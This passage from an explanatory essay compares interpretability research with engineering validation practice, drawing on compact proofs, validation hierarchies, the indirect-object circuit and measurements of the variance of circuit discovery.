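summed over every pair of points *b* and *b*′, where *a* is the direction in which the network measures height. If *z* is right, *ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹) is the identity matrix, so *b*ᵀ*ρb*′ is largest when *b* and *b*′ are the same point. But then the ReLU factor is zero, so these large products cost the right answer nothing. For a wrong answer, large products can fall on other pairs, where the minus sign turns them into a penalty.

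The formula explains two earlier puzzles. Chughtai and colleagues had wondered why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that is also four-dimensional. The standard representation needs 5 points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the order of popularity matches the number of points rather than the dimension. Stander and colleagues had thought it strange, on the matrix account, that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. For any number *s*, ReLU(*s*) = (*s* + |*s*|)/2, and the *s*/2 parts cancel across the whole sum. The replacement therefore only doubles the scores, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

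### What the compact proofs established

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a *compact proof*. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A bad explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy, but the network still reaches it.

1. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
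2. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the runner-up's in the idealised network. The formula treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

Running a network on all 14,400 pairs also proves its accuracy, without any explanation. This took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 for the verifier. The verifier's time excludes the search for an explanation. The researchers ran that search several times per network and kept the explanation with the best guarantee.

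The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and concluded that 45 networks depart from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. The average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4% for all the networks and 91.7% for the other 55. Among networks for only the even permutations of five objects, 78% departed from the explanation. The researchers also failed to get useful guarantees about loss, which reflects a network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

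A similar verifier based on cosets gave no guarantees for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

### Two models of one wing

Engineers can also fit different models to the same measurements. An accurate solution of the beam equations gave a deflection of 40 cm for the test wing, but the engineer measured 43 cm. One colleague might decide that the metal's stiffness is 7% below the handbook value. Another might keep the handbook value and add a term for shear, adjusted to supply the missing 3 cm. Both models would then give 43 cm, and they would agree at every other load because both deflections are proportional to the load. Further load tests on this wing therefore cannot distinguish them.

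Testing a wing half as long can distinguish the two models, if it has the same cross-sections and the same load per metre. Deflection from bending is proportional to the fourth power of the length, and deflection from shear is proportional to the square. The first model attributes all 43 cm of the original wing's deflection to bending, so it predicts 43/16, or 2.7 cm, for the shorter wing. The second attributes 40 cm to bending and 3 cm to shear, so it predicts 40/16 + 3/4, or 3.25 cm.

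Calibration means adjusting a model to match data. The 43 cm measurement can't also validate either model, since the engineers would have adjusted both to match whatever they had measured. Interpretability researchers reuse data in a similar way when they choose a circuit's components for their effect on a score and then report that score on the same prompts. Stander and colleagues' alterations resemble extra loads on the original wing, because the results were similar whether or not a network could be using cosets. The popularity of the standard representation is more like the shorter wing, because it concerns networks to which Wu and colleagues had not fitted their explanation, although they already knew the result.

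*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication on a clock with 165 hours, where some numbers have no inverse. Part of the evidence is that trace-like features explain much of the network's scores. But in the permutation networks, a match of that kind fitted both accounts.

### When several explanations pass

The permutation accounts turned out to be compatible, but explanations that really differ can also pass the same tests. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that several distinct circuits or abstract accounts can match the same behaviour equally well. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when there isn't enough evidence to distinguish it from the alternatives.

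Hadad, Katz and Bassan give a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A network takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has six components with the outputs *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁⊕*x*₂, *x*₁⊕*x*₂ and *x*₂⊕*x*₂. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕, and the result is always *x*₂. The first component alone gives the same result. So do the second and fourth together, since *x*₁⊕(*x*₁⊕*x*₂) = *x*₂. These two circuits share no components, and neither contains a superfluous one. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 match the network on every input.

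Choosing the smallest circuit would single out the first component, but that choice would reflect a preference for simplicity rather than a finding about the network. Removing any one of the first five components from the full network changes its output on some input.

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter way to test an explanation. Researchers state an algorithm, map its variables onto the network's internal values, and check that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding values in the network. Lan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggesting that this test can become too permissive to be informative if any mapping is allowed.

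Suppose a network outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Its first layer copies the bits and its second layer compares them. Someone claims that the first layer already computes *V*, which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise. An unrestricted mapping can translate the first layer's values (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*V*, *x*₁) and back again. For the bits 1 and 0, *V* is 0. Changing *V* to 1 and translating back sets the first layer's values to 1 and 1, so the second layer outputs 0, as the claim predicts. The claim is false, but it passes every such test because the mapping compares the bits.

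If researchers allow only weighted-sum mappings, the claim fails, because no weighted sum of two bits equals *V* in all four cases. But that restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test doesn't check.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) conclude in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". An explanation is identified when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out the alternatives. One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel route. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues got the expected change in behaviour by patching a direction that seemed to carry a feature, and got the same change by patching a direction at right angles to it.

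After Joshi and colleagues checked whether papers claim too much, Lin and Liu checked whether papers state their assumptions. They picked ten papers rather than sampling at random, and one person rated them. None had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires, and three did so partly.

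Two people then rated 30 papers. They again recorded no sections on assumptions, and found that 19 to 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. However, the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. Their count of zero is therefore no evidence about the full texts. Agreement was also low on the two most important questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.26 for stating assumptions and 0.43 for using a score instead.

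One rating in the first sample looks too harsh. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test in the indirect-object circuit paper by Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported large gaps. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is. Lin and Liu say that their argument doesn't depend on the numbers, and the toy network supports them. They want researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

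### What a proof covers

A possible reply is that researchers should prove their explanations instead of testing them. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits in small image classifiers. An ordinary search compares a circuit with the network on sample inputs, but the two may disagree on inputs that weren't tested. Their search uses software to prove that the circuit's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a region around the chosen images. Circuits from an ordinary search met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while every circuit from their search met it by design. The proved circuits were slightly larger and took far longer to find. For one set of small photographs, the average time rose from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes.

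Such a proof removes the uncertainty of checking only a sample of inputs. It covers only the chosen region, and it doesn't show that a search on different data would find the same circuit. It also doesn't rule out other circuits. In the toy network, a proof could certify perfect agreement for the first component, and another could do the same for the second and fourth together.

Checking an explanation against a list of axioms has the same limitation. Suppose the axioms are that a circuit must match the network on every input and that no smaller part of it may do so. Five circuits in the toy network satisfy both. More axioms might leave only one, but researchers would then have to justify their choice of axioms.

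Compact proofs come closer to the mechanism, because the verifier compares the real weights with those of an idealised network. The accuracy guarantee alone isn't evidence for any explanation, since running the network on every input would prove its accuracy without one. The evidence for the explanation is that it shortens the proof while keeping the guarantee tight, so a rival that did this equally well would be equally well supported.

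Even the idealised weights allow more than one description. Wu and colleagues describe them as points that permutations move around, but show that they can also be described as a plane separating the identity matrix from the other matrices. The proof supports both descriptions equally. Someone who only wants to know the network's accuracy has no reason to choose between them, but the choice can matter for predictions about new networks, where counting points correctly ranked the representations by popularity.

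## Validating parts before the whole

Wu and colleagues could run their small networks on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a language model, and engineers can't test a missile or a nuclear reactor under every possible condition. Engineers instead compare a simulation with experiments on single parts of the system, then on larger assemblies, and finally, if they can, on the complete system. They call this a validation hierarchy. Interpretability researchers have run comparable tests on the indirect-object circuit, but spread them over several networks.

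### A missile, taken apart

*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) works through the hierarchy for a hypersonic cruise missile, which is launched from an aircraft and flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The air heats the missile's skin, so a protective coating has to keep the metal underneath cool enough.

The validation hierarchy starts with a complete missile, which has four systems: propulsion, airframe, guidance and warhead. The airframe has subsystems for thermal protection, structure and radar visibility. The level below the thermal protection subsystem consists of simpler experiments on specially built hardware, and the bottom level consists of experiments that isolate a single physical process.

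| Tier | Example | What engineers test | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | The missile in flight | Real hardware, with all the physics at once | A few quantities, usually with no estimate of the measurement error |
| Subsystem | The coating, the metal skin and the control surfaces | Real hardware, usually with three or more kinds of physics | Some of the inputs the simulation needs, including the most important |
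| Benchmark case | Turbulent air over a surface that gives off gas as it wears away | Specially built hardware, with two or three kinds of physics | Most of the inputs, with error estimates |
| Unit problem | Smooth hypersonic flow over a simple shape | High-precision hardware, with one complicated process | All the important inputs, with a thorough error analysis |

(Engineers call the wearing away of the coating "ablation", which has nothing to do with ablation in interpretability.)

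Tests become more realistic but harder to control as engineers move up the table. Engineers can repeat a unit problem at a second laboratory to check whether the first one's instruments were biased, but a missile flight is hard to repeat because it is expensive, tightly scheduled and subject to the weather. The hardware in a unit problem, however, rarely resembles the missile. Oberkampf and Trucano think the benchmark tier is probably the hardest to design, because there engineers switch from dividing up the hardware to dividing up the physics.

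The right hierarchy also depends on the question. For a simulation of vibration, the structural subsystem must include nearly every part of the missile, because all the parts are mechanically connected, although a dummy weight can replace the warhead. Simulating a crash requires a different hierarchy.

### Errors that cancel

Nuclear engineers similarly distinguish *separate-effects tests*, which examine one physical process or one part of a system in isolation, from *integral tests*, which examine how processes and parts interact. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects both from companies that use simulations to show that a reactor would survive an accident. According to the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), separate-effects tests have to show that the model of each important process is adequate and establish how uncertain it is, while integral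 tests have to show that the simulation gets the interactions right. Oberkampf and colleagues place integral tests at the top of the validation hierarchy and separate-effects tests lower down.

The lower tiers are necessary even when agreement at the top is good, because the errors in two parts of a model can cancel. Suppose the air delivers 100 units of heat per second to the missile's coating, which lets 20% through, so 20 units reach the metal. A faulty model might have 125 units arriving and 16% getting through, which also gives 20. A flight test that recorded only the metal's temperature would show perfect agreement. If the designers then switch to a coating that lets 10% through, and enter that figure correctly, the model predicts 12.5 units instead of 10, a 25% error that nobody could have detected from the flight test.

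The NRC therefore wants simulations compared with every important variable that a test measures. An engineer who had also measured the heat arriving at the coating would have found the error before anyone changed the design. The NRC treats records from working power plants only as supporting evidence, because plant instruments usually don't give enough detail to test individual models.

A model that matches experiments on each part can still be wrong about the whole. Oberkampf and Trucano acknowledge that the validation hierarchy "rests heavily on linear-system thinking", because engineers build confidence in the whole from confidence in the parts. The approach is weaker where the parts interact in strongly nonlinear ways, which is a serious limitation when applying it to a neural network.

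### One head

The indirect-object circuit also has a natural hierarchy, although the researchers who studied it did not arrange their experiments this way. The lowest level is the function of a single attention head. The next levels are, in order, the interactions between heads, the isolated circuit performing its task, and the full network processing ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues tested what each group of heads does, but on the same kind of sentence they had used to find the circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran a stronger test in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the network, and then gave it a different task. The prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The network's answer was always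 one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

In the indirect-object task, one head in layer 19, a negative name mover, attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. It contributes more to the right answer than any other head in this network. In the colour task, it was almost inactive and attended mostly to the first token. Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the two wrong colours instead. If the head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, this change should reduce the network's mistakes. Accuracy rose to 78.1%. This is a good separate-effects test because it applies a description from one task to another.

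The negative heads also show how a description can change with wider testing. In GPT-2 small they make the network worse at the task, which is why Wang and colleagues speculated about hedging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that the equivalent heads help in Pythia, a family of open models. By then, other researchers had described such heads as *copy suppression* heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared if the network is about to predict it strongly. This explains both results. The heads do harm when the word they suppress is the right name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the signal reaches these heads, so they suppress the one that has appeared more often, which is the wrong one.

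The evidence for the name mover heads is narrower. Tigges and colleagues point out that nobody had characterised what these heads do across the full range of text a language model processes. An engineer would say that the separate-effects tests of these heads cover too small a range of conditions.

### Heads acting on one another

Merullo and colleagues also tested the interaction between inhibition heads and mover heads. In the indirect-object circuit, inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active, but their signal didn't help because they spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the wrong colours.

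| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative name mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that they had found a way to improve the network. The better evidence comes from the mover heads, which they didn't alter. After they changed the inhibition heads, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The more a head had acted as a mover before the intervention, the more its contribution tended to grow (a rank correlation of 0.69). One of the inhibition heads also affects the output directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

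This is a small integral test, and the account of the circuit passed it. But the account predicted only the direction of each change, not how far the movers' attention should shift, so a link half or twice as strong would also have passed. Wang and colleagues traced the same link in GPT-2 small by path patching, but only on their own sentences.

### The circuit on its task

Researchers have tested this tier more than any other. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit keeps 87% of the network's preference for the right name, but that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the network very differently.

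A circuit can also have a high average score without explaining the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 sentences, of which the network gets 640 wrong. A circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the network on 98.9% of these sentences and explain none of its errors. The study therefore searches 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence for additions to the original circuit that make it reproduce the mistakes too. It holds out 17,416 sentences, including 177 of the errors, to check the result. No pair of names appears in both the held-out sentences and those used for the search, so a circuit can't do well on the held-out sentences just by fitting particular pairs.

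This is close to the NRC's request to compare every important variable. It is also the part of the task that matters most for safety, because people rarely need an explanation of why a model got something right.

Another weakness is that one circuit may not fit every sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a separate circuit for each sentence that a model completes correctly. The circuits clustered by prompt format, although many of the signals passing between heads were the same across formats. A circuit averaged over all the sentences may therefore not describe any of them exactly.

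### The full network on ordinary text

The top tier, where the whole system is tested, gives the least data for a missile but could give the most for a language model, because anyone with the weights can run the whole network on as much text as they like and record every internal value. The difficulty is deciding what to measure and what to compare it with. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the network favored one of two names over the other, and they replaced the outputs of the rest of the network with averages from matching sentences. A newspaper paragraph may contain six names or none, and there are no matching sentences to average over.

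The account also leaves out when the circuit should operate. To test the circuit at this tier, researchers would need to predict which ordinary passages will activate it, what it will do there, and how the network's output will change without it, then run the network and check those predictions. Wang et al., Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. did not carry out this full test.

### The same circuit in other networks

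Tigges and colleagues could test many versions of the same model, which engineers can rarely do with a missile, because Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers searched at each stage for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full network's performance.

The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at about the time the models learned the task or just before. Later, individual heads sometimes weakened and others took over their function, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components. So further training can make a statement such as "this head copies the name" false even though the network still finds the repeated name and rules it out.

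These tests covered many models but not in much depth. The researchers used only 70 indirect-object sentences. They didn't repeat the completeness test that had exposed the largest gaps in the original circuit, a test they describe as complex and resource-intensive. They also didn't study any fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use), although most deployed models are fine-tuned.

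*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the comparison to newer models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The study looks for a *core* rather than heads. A core is a few directions in a network's internal values that carry the answer. Reversing the core at the last word of the sentence reversed the answer in all six models. The models' cores also resembled one another in ways that neither the sentence template nor the right answer could explain. Their strongest correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the researchers shuffled the prompts.

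The result held across models from several companies. But when the researchers tried new sentence frames and names, the cores they had taken from a single point in each network fell short of the study's own cutoff.

At the other extreme, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) covers networks without MLPs and a much simpler version of the task. These networks are easier to analyse but less realistic, like the hardware built specially for a benchmark case.

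### When other heads take over

When researchers disable the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over. Because of such *self-repair*, the effect of removing a head can badly understate what the head does.

The distinction between separate and integral effects applies to attention heads. Researchers can measure a head's *direct effect* by changing its output while holding every later component fixed, and its *total effect* by letting the later components respond. In the original study, the logit difference was 3.56, and removing the name movers lowered it by 5%, or 0.18. If the name movers directly supplied 3.0 of that difference (a hypothetical figure), the other heads must have compensated for 2.82. A claim about a head needs both measurements, because a researcher could conclude from the total effect alone that the name movers hardly matter, or wrongly predict from the direct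 effect alone that the network fails without them.

"Repair" may not be the right word. A copy suppression head lowers the score of a name that the network is about to predict. If researchers disable the name movers, the prediction weakens, the head suppresses it less, and the score partly recovers. This recovery comes from weaker suppression, not from a backup component switching on.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose: Counterweights and the Semblance of Self-Repair* (2026) describes a way to distinguish a counterweight from a true backup in GPT-2 small. The researchers swap values from a second prompt into two name movers at seven strengths, instead of removing the heads outright. The mildest change halves the pair's signal, and the most extreme reverses it and makes it seven times as strong. A counterweight should respond in proportion even to the mildest change, whereas a true backup might do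 nothing until the loss became large. A single all-or-nothing ablation can't show this difference. The experiment leaves out two other heads of the circuit because they are in the same layer as the pair, and a change in one layer can affect only later layers.

### Heads with more than one job

Merullo and colleagues compared the most important heads for the indirect-object and colour tasks. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 mattered for both. Three heads specific to the colour task gather information about the object in question. When the researchers stopped these three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing among the three colours at random. Doing the same to three other heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

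Not every pair of tasks overlaps like this. Merullo and colleagues note that the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year has almost nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit. The overlap they found may be partly due to their choice of tasks, since both end with the network copying a word from the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem about its own results, because two tasks that both require a yes-or-no answer may share only the heads that produce the answer. It also cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who found that the indirect-object circuit was reused on altered prompts but with extra connections. The paper concludes that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting.

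Reuse makes the lower tiers more valuable. Engineers can measure a metal's thermal conductivity once and use the figure in many designs, and a well-tested description of a head could likewise help explain many behaviours. But reuse also makes the upper tiers harder to validate. An account of a head's role in one task does not describe its other roles, so a developer who disabled the head to stop one behaviour might damage several others. A head can also be active without being useful. In the colour task, replacing the inhibition heads' normal output slightly improved the network's preference for the right answer.

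### Explanations that fit only one dataset

Lan and colleagues use the term *interpretability illusion* for a plausible explanation that fails on broader data or deliberately altered inputs. They recommend testing explanations on both.

The label "name mover" is a mild example. It wasn't exactly wrong, but it described the dataset as much as the head. The candidate words in the original sentences were always names, so the data couldn't distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies whatever it attends to. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found many of the same mover heads copying colours.

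Joshi and colleagues discuss a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Suppose that changing certain internal values makes the model stop refusing on a set of test prompts. This shows that the values affect refusal under those conditions, but not that they are the whole mechanism or that they will work the same way on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. A safety team relying on the explanation would care mostly about new jailbreaks.

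### Before claiming it of a deployed model

How many tiers a researcher needs to test depends on the claim. Someone who claims only that a deployed model contains a head that lowers the score of repeated words needs to test just the bottom tier, on a wide range of text. But someone who claims that the model refuses dangerous requests *because of* a particular circuit, and wants others to rely on that, needs to test all four.

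- The jobs of the individual heads should hold on ordinary text, and researchers should look for other jobs the same heads do.
- The links between heads should have the predicted effect, both with later components held fixed and with them free to respond.
- The isolated circuit should match the network on new wording, and it should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes.
- The explanation should predict what the full network does on the kind of text that users actually write, including when someone intervenes on the circuit.

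For the last of these, researchers could adopt a rule from Oberkampf and Trucano, who recommend that the simulation team not see the measurements until it has presented its predictions with error estimates. This prevents the team from adjusting its model to fit the measurements and then treating the fit as validation.

All four tests should also use the same version of the model. The NRC requires companies to test the exact version of the simulation they submit, because small changes can have unexpected effects. The case for this is stronger for language models, because attention heads can change function during training. If a developer fine-tunes the model, someone should at least repeat the tests of individual heads and the links between them.

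By this standard, nobody could yet claim that a deployed model has even the indirect-object circuit. The best evidence for the isolated circuit comes from GPT-2 small, the best evidence for the links between heads comes from GPT-2 medium, and the evidence about training comes from Pythia. Together, these results make it likely that many language models identify indirect objects in roughly the same way, but they don't show that any particular model in use today does so, or which of its heads are responsible.

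## How much a discovered circuit varies

The indirect-object circuit differs slightly across the networks researchers have examined, but a discovered circuit can also vary within the same network. Repeating an automatic search on GPT-2 small with a new batch of sentences often produces a different set of connections. Either the network handles the new sentences differently, or the search is imprecise. Engineers treat these as two kinds of uncertainty, and they have a rule for judging whether a simulation and an experiment differ by more than the uncertainty can explain.

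### Variability and lack of knowledge

Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* quotes an ASME definition that traces uncertainty to "inherent variability or lack of knowledge". The stiffness of a metal varies from batch to batch, however much engineers measure it. But the stiffness of one particular wing is fixed, so an engineer who doesn't know it can measure it. When a simulation involves both kinds of uncertainty, engineers often separate them by assuming a value for the unknown quantity, calculating the spread that variability produces, and repeating this for other assumed values.

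The effect of a connection in a language model also has both kinds of uncertainty. The effect on the output varies from sentence to sentence, and researchers have to estimate its average over all sentences of some type from a sample. If the effect has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average over *n* sentences has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but does not change *σ*.

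### Simulation minus data

The rule comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. If *S* is the simulation's result and *D* is the measured value, the comparison error is *E* = *S* − *D*. Coleman, who chaired the committee behind the standard, breaks it into four parts:

*E* = model error + input error + numerical error − measurement error.

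The engineer wants to know the model error, which comes from the equations themselves. Nobody knows the exact size of the other three, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each. If these are *u*₁ for the numerical solution, *u*₂ for the inputs and *u*₃ for the data, and they are independent, the combined uncertainty is

*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃²).

If |*E*| is much larger than *u*, the model error is probably close to *E*. If |*E*| is no larger than *u*, the model error is probably about as large as the other errors or smaller, and engineers can't learn more about it from the comparison. To get a 95% interval, they have to assume a distribution for the errors. For a normal distribution, the interval is about *E* ± 2*u*.

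Dowding, Eça and Roache (2020) stress that this is an estimate of the model error, not a pass/fail test.

The rule carries over to circuits. In this invented example, a circuit yields a logit difference of 3.1 and the full network yields 3.5.

- The numerical uncertainty is 0.10, because the averages that replace the rest of the network come from a limited number of sentences.
- The input uncertainty is 0.20, because the list of connections in the circuit is itself an estimate, and another search would have chosen slightly different ones.
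- The data uncertainty is 0.25, because the network's 3.5 is an average over a sample.

Then *E* = 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4, and *u* = √(0.0100 + 0.0400 + 0.0625), or about 0.34. The error is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, and the 95% interval runs from −1.07 to 0.27. The circuit might match the network on average, or it might fall short by almost a third of the network's score. A researcher could claim neither that the circuit reproduces the behaviour nor that it is missing something.

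Measuring the network on four times as many sentences would halve the data uncertainty and lower *u* to 0.26. Halving the numerical uncertainty would lower *u* only to 0.32.

The three uncertainties are assumed here to be independent. In practice, researchers usually run the circuit and the network on the same sentences, so an unusually easy batch raises both scores, and part of the error cancels when they subtract one score from the other. Coleman warns that the simple formula for input uncertainty fails when the simulation and the data share variables, and V&V 20 gives a longer one. Circuit researchers can more simply subtract the two scores for each sentence and estimate the uncertainty of the average difference directly.

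A single average can also hide errors that offset each other, as it did for the indirect-object circuit. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (2024) extends the rule to several measured quantities at once. Researchers could use it to compare a circuit with the network on each sentence template separately.

### Is the ablation an uncertainty?

None of the three uncertainties above covers the choice of ablation, which can change a circuit's score considerably. Whether it should count as uncertainty depends on the claim. If the claim is that the circuit keeps most of the logit difference when averages replace everything else, the ablation is part of the claim and adds nothing to *u*. If the claim is that the circuit performs the task under any reasonable ablation, the choice matters, but it still doesn't belong under the square root, because three ablations that a researcher happened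 to try aren't a random sample.

Combining results from different ablations can also hide a failure. Suppose the circuit scores 3.1, 2.6 and 3.6 under three ablations, with the same *u* of 0.34 each time. Taken separately, the second result gives *E* = −0.9 and an interval from −1.57 to −0.23, so the circuit clearly falls short under that ablation. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.5. If the researcher averages the scores and adds 0.5 to the other uncertainties, *u* rises to 0.60 and the interval runs from −1.6 to 0.8. This interval includes zero, so it no longer shows the shortfall. Reporting one result for each ablation is better.

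### Repeating the search

The input uncertainty of 0.20 represented the possibility that the discovered circuit could have been different. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits vary when found with EAP-IG, one of the two methods that did best on the original InterpBench networks.

1. Pair each prompt with an altered version, such as the same sentence with different names.
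2. Run the network on both and record how much the signal on each connection changes, *a*₁ − *a*₀.
3. Move from the altered prompt to the normal one in *K* small steps, by blending the numbers that represent their words. At each step, compute the gradient *g*, which is how fast the output score would change if the connection's signal changed.
4. Score the connection as (*a*₁ − *a*₀) times the average of the *K* gradients. A signal consists of many numbers, so add up the results for all of them.
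5. Average the scores over all the prompts, keep the connections with the largest scores (ignoring the sign), and drop any that lead nowhere.

Méloux and colleagues varied the data in three ways. They resampled the original prompts 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping), generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The tasks were identifying an indirect object, choosing a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

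The table gives the average Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with 10 connections each, 7 of them shared, score 7/13, or 0.54.

| Task | Network | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
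| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

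The overall averages are 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reaches it.

The paper concludes that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism holds up better when the prompts change. On the indirect-object task, circuits found in the base Llama model by resampling gave a different output from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits found with new datasets. The conclusion is hard to accept from these figures, because a new dataset contains sampling noise too. If it is as large as the original, circuits should vary about as much as they do under resampling. The two tests probably differed in some other way.

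### Where the variation comes from

To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. These measurements involved no approximation, so this variation comes from the network itself. With the fast estimates from plain EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds its own noise.

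Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, but selecting the final connections can bring it back. If an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of that average. Suppose that two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit can include only one of them. If their errors are independent, the sample will rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. The reported circuit then changes, though the two connections matter almost equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap score treats all connections as equally important, so a circuit that scores as unstable might still contain a stable core.

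Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 connections, only 3 of which were also in the study's 28-connection reference circuit. Yet both circuits matched the full network's output about equally well, disagreeing with it on about 20% of inputs.

On the indirect-object task, two circuits with 6 and 9 connections had just one in common. So little overlap isn't surprising, because every circuit in this comparison disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of inputs, and a search that fails to find a working circuit is likely to fail differently each time. Small differences also change the Jaccard index a lot when circuits are very small. Replacing one connection out of six lowers it from 1 to 0.71.

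Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. The most common connection appeared in 91.5% of them and the 50th most common in 49%. The researchers suggest reporting a distribution over circuits instead of a single one. They distinguish instability, which more data or a better approximation might fix, from the problem of several explanations fitting equally well, which would remain even with unlimited data.

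Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better approximation does help. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the signal changes a lot in one step and not at all in another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step:

score = Σ *g*ₖ(*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ), summed over steps *k* from 0 to *K* − 1.

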